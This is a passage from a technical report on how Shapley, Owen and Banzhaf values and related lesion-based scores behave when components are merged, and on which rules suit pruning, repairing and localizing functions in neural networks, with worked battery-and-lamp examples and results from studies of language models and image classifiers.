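The same part can get different scores depending on how the experimenter divides the system into components. Fakhar and Hilgetag call the elements in this kind of analysis "arbitrarily defined". An experimenter must choose the components before scoring them, and the Shapley axioms can't rule out any choice because they hold for any list of components.

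In the example of lamp C with batteries A and B, suppose an engineer tapes the batteries together and lists the pack as one component. The wiring is the same, but the list now has two entries, both necessary for light, so the lamp and the pack each have a Shapley value of 1/2. When the batteries were listed separately, C had 2/3 and the batteries had 1/3 between them. With nine batteries, listing them as one pack would lower C's value from 9/10 to 1/2.

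The Harsanyi dividends show where the change comes from. The separate list has dividends of 1 for {A, C}, 1 for {B, C} and −1 for all three components. On the merged list, all three belong to the same group of two, the pack and the lamp. C's part of the −1 therefore grows from a third to a half, and its score falls to $1/2 + 1/2 - 1/2 = 1/2$. In any system, merging components $i$ and $j$ changes their combined Shapley value by

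$$-\sum_{T \ni i,j} \frac{|T|-2}{|T|\,(|T|-1)}\, d_T.$$

Groups of two contribute nothing to this sum, so merging two components changes their combined score only if the pair interacts jointly with something else. Merging the batteries raises their combined score by 1/6, while merging two parts of a machine that needs all three of its parts lowers theirs by 1/6, from 2/3 to 1/2. *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) shows more generally that merging raises a pair's combined score when the other players make the two less complementary, and lowers it when they make them more complementary. The lamp makes the batteries less complementary because their joint effect is 0 when it is off and −1 when it is on.

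### Sharing among modules first

In 1977 Guillermo Owen proposed a rule for systems whose components come in groups, here called *modules*. The *Owen value* applies the Shapley value twice, first to divide the outcome among the modules and then to divide each module's share among its members. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008) explain in *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* that, in the second step, any subset of a module's members is worth what it would get in the first step if the module's other members were off.

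In the pack, either battery by itself would get 1/2 alongside the lamp, and so would the two together. The Shapley value of this smaller game is 1/4 for each battery, and C gets 1/2.

The same scores result from averaging over only the orders in which each module's members come on consecutively. This excludes the orders A, C, B and B, C, A, and C lights the lamp in both. In the four remaining orders, C lights it twice and each battery lights it once.

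Under the Owen value, the scores of a module's members always add up to the score the module would get if the experimenter listed it as one component. The rule also satisfies an axiom that Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga call *coordination*, which says that a change inside one module doesn't affect the scores outside it, as long as complete modules still produce the same outcomes together. If the engineer puts nine batteries in the pack instead of two, C keeps its 1/2, which is convenient for anyone who wants to score the lamp without examining the individual batteries.

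However, these properties hold for every grouping, including silly ones. Suppose the engineer builds lamp C and battery A into a flashlight and leaves battery B outside as a spare.

| Modules | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| A and B in a pack | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A and C in a flashlight | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| A and B in a pack, modules weighted by size | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

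The flashlight lights without B, so B gets nothing, even though A and B are interchangeable in every lesion experiment. This is consistent with Owen's axioms, which *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) lists as efficiency, additivity, the null-player condition, symmetry between members of the same module and symmetry between whole modules. None of them compares two components in different modules. Anyone using the rule must already know that the modules are real units.

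In economics, the players decide how they are grouped by forming unions. *On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted Services with Multiple Content Providers* (Cho and Yi, 2011) explains the idea behind the Owen value using a labor union, whose members join to get a better bargaining position. Batteries can't group themselves, so the experimenter has to choose how to group them and justify the choice.

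Treating modules equally whatever their size can also lower the scores of parts that are grouped together. In the machine that needs all three parts, each part gets 1/3. If two of them form a module, they drop to 1/4 each and the third part rises to 1/2. Game theorists call this the *Harsanyi paradox*. One response is to weight each module by its number of members, which restores 1/3 for each part. For the lamp, the same weights give the pack 2/3 and C 1/3, which is even further from C's original score.

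A result by Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet, which Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga cite, helps explain this. Weighting by size gives a module the total its members would get if the module stopped working whenever any one of them was missing. Weighting by size is therefore right for a pack that needs both batteries to reach the required voltage, but wrong for this pack, where one battery is a spare.

The Owen value depends on far fewer sets of intact components than the Shapley value, because its orders never leave more than one module partly on. For a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, grouped by layer, it uses about 100 million sets of intact heads, compared with about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for the Shapley value. That is still too many to test, but a random sample is less likely to consist of networks with a few heads missing from every layer.

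### Merging two components under the Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value handles a merger of two components better than the Shapley value, because the merged component's Banzhaf value is the sum of the two original ones. Each battery has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and the pack has 1/2. The game theorist Ehud Lehrer introduced this property as an axiom in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988).

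To see why it holds, take any set $S$ without $i$ and $j$. Adding both at once has the same effect as adding $i$ and then $j$, or $j$ and then $i$. Averaging the two routes gives

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S) = \tfrac12\big[\Delta_i(S) + \Delta_i(S \cup \{j\}) + \Delta_j(S) + \Delta_j(S \cup \{i\})\big].$$

The average of the left side over all such $S$ is the merged component's Banzhaf value. The average of the right side is $\beta_i + \beta_j$, because the Banzhaf value gives equal weight to the cases where the other component is off and those where it is on.

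Casajus (2010) proved in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* that only the Banzhaf value satisfies both this merging property and the dummy axiom. Earlier theorems, including one of his own, also assumed symmetry or something close to it, but he showed that symmetry follows from the other two conditions. The Shapley value keeps the same total only when *all* the components merge into one.

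Lehrer's property covers only the merged pair, so the values of other components can change. C's Banzhaf value, for example, falls from 3/4 to 1/2 when the batteries merge. The Banzhaf value is calculated as if each listed component were on half the time. At least one of two separate batteries therefore works three quarters of the time, while the merged pack works only half the time.

The property also does not extend to merging three or more components. In the machine that needs all three parts, each part has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. Merging two of them gives a component with a value of 1/2, the sum of their values, but it also raises the third part's value to 1/2. Merging all three gives 1, although their original values add up to 3/4. An experimenter who adds up the Banzhaf values of a layer's 12 heads may therefore not get the layer's value.

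### Can any rule be immune?

*Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games* (van den Brink, 2009) proves that no rule can at once keep the total fixed, give nothing to useless components, and give every merged pair the sum of its members' scores.

The lamp example is enough to show the conflict. If the engineer merges A and C into the flashlight, B adds nothing, so B must score 0 and the flashlight 1. A and C must therefore together score 1 when all the parts are listed separately, and efficiency leaves 0 for B on that list. Merging B and C instead shows that A also scores 0 on that list, so C scores 1. If the engineer then merges A and B into a pack, the pack must score 0 and the lamp 1.

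Another system has one battery pack and two lamps, either of which gives enough light. By the same reasoning, the pack scores 1 and each lamp scores 0, so merging the lamps gives a single light that scores 0. But this merger and the previous one produce the same two-part system, with one power source and one light, both necessary. The rule would therefore have to give the light a score of both 1 and 0.

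Dropping the condition on useless components doesn't help much, because the resulting rules don't distinguish useful components from useless ones. Van den Brink shows that if symmetry replaces the condition, only an equal split among all components remains. If linearity replaces it, the rule must divide the total in proportions fixed in advance, whatever the components do.

Rules that meet weaker demands also depend on how the system is divided. *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) studies rules that divide the whole outcome and give every set of players at least what it could earn alone, whenever such a division exists. It shows that if such a rule also doesn't depend on players' names, players can sometimes gain by merging and sometimes by splitting. Its example of a beneficial merger is the same game as the lamp example. There, the egalitarian least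 core, a nonlinear rule of this type, gives the separate batteries nothing and the pack 1/2.

| Rule | A and B, listed separately | The pack, listed as one | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 in total | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 in total | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Single-lesion score | 0 in total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Egalitarian least core | 0 in total | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

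Only the single-lesion score leaves C's value unchanged. It does so in every system, because removing C from the whole has the same effect however the other parts are grouped. But it also jumps the most for the batteries.

In *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes* (2009), van den Brink avoids the impossibility by considering players in a network without cycles, where only connected players can cooperate and only neighbors can merge. Several rules then satisfy suitably adapted versions of all three conditions. If the lamp connects to each battery but the batteries don't connect to each other, these rules give C everything. The problem with the pack doesn't arise because the batteries aren't neighbors and so can't merge into one. The rules don't cover most neural networks, since a single skip connection around a layer forms a cycle.

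The problem mostly disappears for machines that wear out, because the way an engineer lists the parts doesn't change when the machine fails. If the lamp's parts have equal and independent lifetimes, C has a 2/3 chance of being the part whose failure puts out the light, whether or not the batteries are taped together. The merged list's scores of 1/2 and 1/2 would be right if the battery pack and C were equally likely to fail first, but a pack with a spare battery usually outlasts C. An engineer can correct the scores by using the pack's real lifetime. A trained network's parts have no lifetimes, so this correction isn't available and the scores still depend on the choice of list.

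### Neurons or connections?

Fakhar and Hilgetag scored both the neurons and the connections of their game-playing network. To lesion a neuron, they disabled all the connections into and out of it.

Single lesions gave inconsistent results for neurons and connections. The importance of the two top-ranked neurons, inputs −1 and −9, could plausibly come from one connection each, to neurons 4 and 2. But the top-ranked connection was neuron 0's connection to itself, and disabling all 11 of neuron 0's connections, including that one, did almost no harm.

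The Shapley values for neurons and connections agreed much better. Neuron 0 ranked first among neurons, and its self-connection ranked first among connections. Neuron −4 and its connection to neuron 0 both had negative scores. Fakhar and Hilgetag consider it a strength of the method that the most critical connections belonged to the most critical neurons.

The agreement is encouraging, but no axiom guarantees it, and the explanation for the connections doesn't apply to the neurons. Neuron lesions can't freeze the player by cutting neuron 0's self-connection while sparing its input from neuron −4, because lesioning neuron 0 removes both connections and sparing neuron 0 leaves its self-connection intact. Neuron 0 must therefore rank first among the neurons for some other reason, perhaps its effect when many other neurons are off.

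Neurons aren't modules of connections in Owen's sense either. The Owen value needs modules that don't overlap, and the connection from −4 to 0 belongs to both neurons. A researcher could assign each connection to the neuron that receives it, but assigning it to the sender would be just as reasonable and could give different scores.

### Choosing the parts

A system's wiring can rule out some groupings of its parts. The battery pack behaves like a single part that is either on or off, because the rest of the lamp's circuit responds only to whether at least one of the two batteries works. The flashlight can't be treated as a single on/off part, because two states can't represent the three cases it produces. If its lamp and battery both work, there is light. If only its lamp works, the result depends on battery B. If its lamp is broken, there is no light.

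Layers of a language model generally fail this test. The attention heads in a layer each add their own signal to the model's running total, and later components can respond to one head's signal and not to another's, so a layer need not act as a single unit. The share of Llama3 70B's performance that Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi attributed to four layers might well have been different if they had scored the parts of each layer separately and added up the results.

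In biology, the available lesions limit how finely a system can be divided. Cooling a region of a cat's brain shuts down many cells at once, and if two components are always shut down together, the data can support only a joint score for them. Software has no such limit, since a researcher can disable anything from one connection to a whole layer. Researchers can also train a second network to extract recurring patterns, or *features*, from a model's activity and then lesion those. They decide beforehand how many features the second network can extract, so they explicitly set how finely the model is divided.

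In artificial networks, the best guide to choosing the parts is usually the decision that the scores will inform. An engineer should list single batteries if they can be replaced separately, and whole packs otherwise. A researcher who plans to remove attention heads one by one should list the heads, even if scoring layers would take less computation.

Lists that mix components of different sizes need the most care. Studies of language models often list every attention head separately but treat each layer's block of neurons (3,072 of them in GPT-2 small) as one component. The Shapley value then gives a single head and an entire block the same chance of being added at any point in the order, which is hard to justify unless the researcher is choosing between removing one head and removing one block. Recomputing the scores with each layer's heads merged into one component would show how much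 the ranking depends on how the components were divided.

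## Which rule fits pruning, repair and localization?

People usually score components to decide how to shrink a system, how to repair it, or which parts carry out some function. Each task has its own formula, and none is an average over all intact sets.

*Pruning* keeps $k$ components and gives up as little of the outcome as possible:

$$\max_{|S| = k} v(S).$$

*Repair* starts from the present state, in which only the components in $T$ work. The engineer restores the missing component that helps most or, if a working component does harm, removes it:

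$$\max_{i \notin T}\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{i \in T}\big[v(T \setminus \{i\}) - v(T)\big].$$

*Localization* looks for a small set $L$ that accounts for the outcome in one of two senses. $L$ is *sufficient* if it produces nearly the whole outcome by itself, so that $v(L) \approx v(N)$. It is *necessary* if removing it destroys the outcome, so that $v(N \setminus L) \approx v(\emptyset)$. For lamp C with batteries A and B, the smallest sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, while the smallest necessary set is {C}. The set {A, B} is also necessary, because the lamp goes out if both batteries are removed, though it stays lit if only one is.

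### Why equal scores are a problem for pruning

Suppose a workshop earns 1 if generator A or generator B works, and machine D, which has its own power supply, earns another 0.6. The best single component to keep is either generator, which earns 1. The best pair is D and one generator, which earn 1.6.

| Rule | A | B | D | Keeping the top one earns | Keeping the top two earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
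| Shapley or Banzhaf value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Single-lesion score | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Largest marginal contribution | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gains in the fixed order A, D, B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |

The generators are interchangeable, so every symmetric rule gives them equal scores. If they score above D, an engineer who keeps the top two components keeps both generators and gets only 1. If they score below D, an engineer who keeps only the top component keeps D and gets only 0.6. If all three tie, the result depends on how the tie is broken. So no symmetric rule reliably picks the best set both when the engineer keeps one component and when the engineer keeps two.

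The ranking A, D, B is right at both. It comes from the fixed-order rule, which satisfies every Shapley axiom except symmetry. The rule gives interchangeable parts unequal scores, which makes it a poor measure of importance, but pruning needs unequal scores because B adds nothing once A is kept. The order A, D, B also has the highest inclusion AUC, the measure that Li and colleagues use to judge rankings. Its outcomes sum to 4.2, compared with 3.8 for the Shapley ranking.

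Giving up symmetry doesn't always help. Suppose X scores 3 alone, while Y and Z score 10 together and nothing separately. X is the best single component, but Y and Z are the best pair, so no ranking, symmetric or not, selects the best set at both sizes.

In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) found a mild case of this in a language model. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better models. Removing layer 27 alone did the least harm, yet the best pair to remove was layers 10 and 11, which gave a perplexity of 15.43, compared with 15.45 for layers 27 and 10. Ranking the layers once would have led an engineer to the slightly worse pair, as would removing layer 27 and then retesting the others.

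### How far rankings fall short in language models

A model with 32 layers has about 10.5 million sets of eight layers to remove, so engineers rarely know how close their choice is to the best one. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, made the problem small enough to solve exactly. They divided each of four language models into 14 to 20 groups of two layers and tested the removal of every set of up to six groups (four in the largest model), about 53,000 pruned models in total.

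Removing the four groups with the lowest single-lesion scores gave a perplexity 33% above the optimum in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma-3-4B. The lowest-scoring groups tend to be close together in the network, and removing two neighbors usually harms the model more than the sum of their separate effects. Neighbors behave like partial backups for each other, so a method that scores groups one at a time removes both.

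A *greedy* search removes the least harmful component, measures the remaining ones again without it, and repeats. Removing eight of 32 layers this way takes 228 tests. In Su and colleagues' data, a greedy method called SLEB found the exact optimum in 13 of 20 cases. It missed the other seven because it can't undo an earlier removal.

Adding interaction scores for pairs does not automatically fix a ranking. When Su and colleagues predicted the damage from removing sets of groups using only the effects of single groups and pairs, the sets that looked best were between 189 and 226,000 times worse than the optimum. Each model has a few critical groups, and removing any one of them wrecks the model. Suppose removing any one of four such groups raises the loss by 5, and removing two or more also raises it by 5. Every pair then has an interaction of −5. The predicted change in loss from removing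 all four is $4 \times 5 - 6 \times 5 = -10$, although the loss would actually rise by 5.

Pairs work much better when their terms can't cancel the damage in this way. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, pruned models whose layers contain many blocks of neurons, called *experts*. A part called the router chooses a few experts for each *token* (a word or piece of a word). Their method, HOPE, picks the set $P$ of experts to remove by minimizing

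$$\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in P} F_{ij},$$

where $F_{ij}$ measures how much experts $i$ and $j$ both contribute to the tokens that use them together. No $F_{ij}$ is negative, so removing more experts never appears to help.

If HOPE ignores the pairs, it chooses the same experts as REAP, a leading method that scores each expert separately, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of whether interactions matter. Across 54 combinations of model, data, benchmark and pruning rate, HOPE had an average rank of 2.07 among five methods. When the methods removed 40% or 50% of the experts, HOPE's average rank was 1.58 and REAP's was 2.42. At these pruning rates, HOPE also beat REAP in every test on a difficult programming benchmark, by 2.8 points on average. Both methods score experts from the intact model's activity, without lesions.

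Interactions don't always make a large difference. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of choosing which seven or nine layers to remove from three 8-billion-parameter models. The best search lowered average perplexity by between 0% and 15% compared with ranking the layers once, and some elaborate searches did worse than that ranking. Su and colleagues found weaker interactions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B than in the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which may partly explain why the two studies' results look so different.

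The choice of $v$ mattered far more in Kim and colleagues' experiments. When they ranked Qwen3 8B's layers by perplexity and removed seven, the pruned model's average perplexity was 25. When they ranked the layers by performance on commonsense questions instead, it was 7,165. Search also helped more on some measures than on others. With nine layers removed, the same model answered 60% of reasoning questions correctly when greedy search chose the layers and 53% when a single ranking did. But with seven layers removed from Llama 3.1 8B, the single ranking did better than greedy search.

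### Measuring the system that people will use

Engineers often adjust a pruned model before using it, and the adjustment can change which layers they should remove. Su and colleagues replaced each run of removed layers with a *linear map*, a simple formula fitted to imitate what those layers did. Because one map can replace several neighboring layers, it offsets much of the extra damage from removing them together.

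Without the map, the best way to remove four or more groups was always to spread the removals over two or three places. With it, the best choice was a single block, or a block and one other run. The difference is large for Llama-3.1-8B with six groups removed:

| Removed groups | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (the intact model) | 13.7 |
| Best set without the map, no map added | 84.2 |
| The same set, map added afterwards | 44.1 |
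| Best set when every candidate has the map | 35.1 |

A greedy search that included the map in every test came within 3.4% of the exact optimum on all four models. The Shapley axioms take $v$ as given, so they can't determine whether it should measure the adjusted or the unadjusted model. Even exact Shapley values may therefore score the wrong system if they are computed for the unadjusted model.

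### Where Shapley rankings do well

Shapley values are often useful for pruning, even though they measure something other than what pruning requires. Ding and colleagues compared estimated Shapley values with SLEB on three models, removing 3, 6, 9 or 12 layers. On one standard text collection, the Shapley ranking gave a lower perplexity in 8 of the 12 cases. With nine layers removed from Llama 3 8B, perplexity was 45 with the Shapley ranking and 64 with SLEB. With 12 removed, SLEB did better, with a perplexity of 127 compared with 305 for the Shapley ranking.

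Averaging over many sets may help because Ding and colleagues chose layers using only ten sample texts. A greedy search can pick a layer that happens not to matter for those ten. An average is less sensitive to any one measurement. They also defined $v$ as the intact model's perplexity divided by the pruned model's, so all badly broken models score close to 0 and the differences between them have little effect on the average.

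A method can be described as Shapley-based without being guaranteed to satisfy the Shapley axioms. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) scores experts by counting which combinations the router selects and estimating what each expert adds to them. It does this without lesioning any experts, and Zhang says the scores are not exact Shapley values. *SHAPE* may still prune well, but Shapley's uniqueness theorem is no reason to expect it to.

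*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the scores to divide a fixed pruning budget among a model's layers, removing fewer weights from the layers that contribute more. This is closer to the scores' original purpose, because there is a total to divide. But the best division depends on how much damage removing the next weight would do in each layer, and a layer that contributes a great deal overall can still have many weights that could be removed with little damage.

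Other recent methods update their scores during pruning. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recalculates gradient-based scores for attention heads after every removal, because the old scores become outdated. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the damage from removing each unit depend on which units have already been removed. Neither method gives a component one score for all purposes, which seems right for pruning.

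### Tests that remove the top-ranked components

Most experiments on neural networks check a ranking of components by removing those at the top or the bottom. Ghorbani and Zou did this with Inception-v3. They calculated the scores on half of a set of 50,000 photographs and kept the other half for testing. Removing the top 20 filters almost destroyed the network's accuracy, and removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. When the filters were ranked by conductance, the gradient-based score, it took twice as many removals to reach chance.

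They also ranked filters by their Shapley value for recognizing one class at a time. After they removed the top 10 filters for carousels, the network recognized 20% of carousels, compared with 64% when they removed the top 10 by conductance. With 20 filters removed, the figures were 8% and 40%. The Shapley ranking also beat ranking by single lesions in the four classes they present.

Their algorithm for finding the top 100 filters makes little use of the efficiency axiom. It keeps sampling only the filters that might fall on either side of the cutoff and leaves the other scores imprecise. This took about a tenth as many samples as estimating every score accurately. Fewer samples are enough because the experiment depends on which filters matter most, not on each filter's exact share.

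Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated the Shapley value of each of the 256 experts in the language model Mixtral 8x7B. They had the model add, subtract and multiply large numbers, and sampled 1,000 random orders of the experts. Then they removed experts and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The intact model solved about 65% of them.

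| Experts removed | Effect on GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked 1 | Slight rise |
| Lowest-ranked 5 | Down 4 points on average |
| Lowest-ranked 70 | Down 14 points |
| Top-ranked 1 | About the same loss as the lowest 70 |
| Top-ranked 40 | Falls to zero |

The ranking clearly separates important experts from unimportant ones, and it carries over from plain arithmetic to word problems. The experiment doesn't show that the Shapley value was the best way to get such a ranking. The calculation took almost nine days on one processor and could require up to 256,000 lesioned versions of the model, whereas single lesions would require 256. Single lesions would also have found the most important expert in the first layer, because removing it alone cut average accuracy on the original tasks by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer had little effect.

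### Repair when the fault is known, and when it isn't

An engineer who knows which parts of a machine have failed doesn't need to average each part's effect over different sets of working parts. When lamp C and battery A are broken and battery B works, replacing C restores the light but replacing A doesn't. When both batteries are dead and C works, replacing either battery restores the light, and C's higher Shapley value is irrelevant.

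Averages become useful when the engineer knows only that the lamp is out. Suppose each part $i$ works with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. Replacing part $i$ fixes the lamp if that part is broken and also critical, so the chance of success is

$$\frac{(1-p_i)\,I_i^B(p)}{1-h(p)},$$

where $I_i^B$ is the Birnbaum importance and $1-h(p)$ is the probability that the lamp is out.

| Probability that each part works | Replacing A succeeds | Replacing B succeeds | Replacing C succeeds |
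|---|---|---|---|
| Every part 90% | 8% | 8% | 91% |
| Batteries 90%, lamp 99.9% | 91% | 91% | 9% |

The percentages can add up to more than 100% because replacing either battery works when both are dead. A mechanic who always started with the part with the highest Shapley value would check C first in both cases, and would usually be wrong in the second.

### Repair by removing harmful components

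Researchers can sometimes repair a trained network by switching off the parts that cause a fault. Ghorbani and Zou tried this on a SqueezeNet network that classifies faces by gender. It was right for only 54.7% of black women in a collection of portraits that represents black women, black men, white women and white men equally. They set $v$ to accuracy on this collection and removed the filters with the most negative Shapley values. Accuracy for black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the kind of photographs the network was trained on fell only slightly.

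Conductance reached an average of only 88.7% after 105 filters were removed, many more than the Shapley repair needed. It also needs a smooth substitute for accuracy, which lesions measure directly. The scores and results come from the same collection of portraits, so the improvement could be smaller on new faces.

In a second test, attackers altered pictures very slightly to make Inception-v3 choose a wrong class. Ghorbani and Zou defined $v$ as the attacks' success rate minus accuracy on unaltered pictures, then removed the 16 filters with the highest scores. The attacks' success rate fell from almost 100% to 0.1%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. Removing 20 filters chosen by conductance had the same effect on the attacks but reduced ordinary accuracy to 53%. The repair is limited, because an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design new attacks. But it uses additivity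 well, because each filter's score is its contribution to the attacks' success rate minus its contribution to ordinary accuracy.

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* uses a method called COAR, which switches off a random 5% or 10% of a network's components many times, then fits a regression that predicts the outcome by adding up component scores. This ranks components much as a weighted Banzhaf value would if each component worked with probability 0.95 or 0.9. Unlike the Shapley value, the scores therefore describe a nearly intact network.

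The researchers tested these predictions on new random lesions of an image classifier with 22,720 filters. With 5% of the filters switched off, the predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured outcomes. The best of the four rival methods, which predicts from single lesions, reached 0.34. In a smaller network, COAR's correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of filters switched off rose from 10% to 15%. Adding up scores works surprisingly well, at least for random sets about as large as those used to fit the scores.

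To repair a fault, the researchers compare each component's scores on examples that show the fault with its scores on other examples. They then switch off the components whose scores differ most in the harmful direction.

| Fault | Components removed | Accuracy on affected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Birds in unusual surroundings | 210 of 22,720 | 64% to 83% |
| Faces from a poorly served group | 26 of 22,720 | 47% to 85% |
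| Pictures with a planted blue square that makes the network answer "airplane" | 25 (about 1%) | 37% to 84% |

The second repair lowered the network's overall accuracy by 5%, while the other two had little or no effect on ordinary examples. The blue-square repair needed only ten pairs of pictures, with and without the square. The researchers could also correct individual mistakes. For example, switching off three filters changed one answer from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen".

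These results are strong evidence that additive scores can guide small repairs. Removing 1% of the components leaves most of the network intact, so interactions are less likely to make the prediction wrong. That argument is much weaker for pruning half of a network. Even for small repairs, a ranking does not select components at random, and two components that back each other up may both look safe to remove. The researchers therefore needed to test the repaired network, and engineers should too.

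### Localizing a function

Removing the top-ranked components tests whether they are necessary, and keeping only those components tests whether they are sufficient. Dixit and colleagues ran both tests on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. They ranked the 200 neurons in each network's middle layer by Shapley value.

| Training method | Without the top 40 neurons | Without the other 160 |
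|---|---|---|
| With a penalty on large weights | Accuracy falls to chance | No change |
| Without a penalty | Accuracy falls to 50% | Slight fall |

In networks trained with a penalty, the same 40 neurons are both necessary and sufficient for the task, so it is reasonable to say they carry it out. In the other networks, the top 40 are nearly sufficient but not necessary, because the remaining neurons can perform much of the task without them. The Shapley ranking was good at finding a sufficient set, but the researchers had to test both necessity and sufficiency because the scores alone don't show whether the task is localized.

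Components can also be necessary without being sufficient. The components that Oskin identified behind a language model's predictions were usually necessary, but keeping only them rarely preserved the prediction. Self-repair can make a set of components look unnecessary, because later components make up for its absence.

A Shapley ranking can also miss a sufficient set. Suppose the lamp has nine batteries, any one of which can light it, and a separate night light adds 0.05 to the outcome. Each battery has a Shapley value of 1/90, or about 0.01, so the night light ranks above every battery. The top two components are the lamp and the night light, which together produce 0.05, while the lamp and one battery would produce 1.

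### Does finding a function tell people where to change it?

Many researchers have assumed that the best way to change a model's behavior is to find and edit the components responsible for it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with 652 facts that the language model GPT-J gets right, such as the country where a university is located.

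They located each fact by *causal tracing*. They added noise to the name of the subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the normal output of a few neighboring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. In this report's terms, this recovery is the layers' marginal contribution to one particular damaged state. They then used a method called ROME to rewrite weights in a single layer so that the model would state a chosen falsehood instead of the fact.

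Edits worked about as well in layers where tracing had not located the fact. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across the layers tested, the layer that ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results explained another 0.1%.

ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. The large effect of the choice of layer may come mostly from failures at that last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the task closely resembled tracing itself, with the model having to give the right answer despite noise in the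 subject's name.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are different problems, since tracing shows where the model carries a fact and an edit to another layer can override that information. They studied short factual statements in models with up to 6 billion parameters, and they did not test Shapley values. Still, a better way of averaging lesion results probably wouldn't predict the effect of an edit. The function $v(S)$ records what happens when components are on or off, but an edit gives a component new contents, so no rule can calculate the edit's effect from those outcomes.

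### Choosing a rule for the task

The table matches each task with a rule that fits it. None of the tasks requires the shares to add up to the whole outcome.

| Task | Rule that fits | Which axioms the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prune to a fixed size | Search over sets, measuring again after each removal | Zero for useless parts. Symmetry gets in the way |
| Repair a known failure | Gain from restoring each broken part in the present state | Symmetry among the broken parts, dummy and additivity, all of which follow from the formula |
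| Repair an unknown failure | Chance that replacing each part fixes the system | Zero for useless parts. Symmetry only if the parts are equally reliable |
| Remove a few harmful parts | Additive scores from light lesions, followed by a test of the chosen set | Dummy, and additivity when the goal combines several measures |
| Locate a function | Tests of whether whole sets are sufficient or necessary | Zero for useless parts |
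| Rewrite a component's contents | Trial edits in several places | None, because lesions don't measure the effect of an edit |
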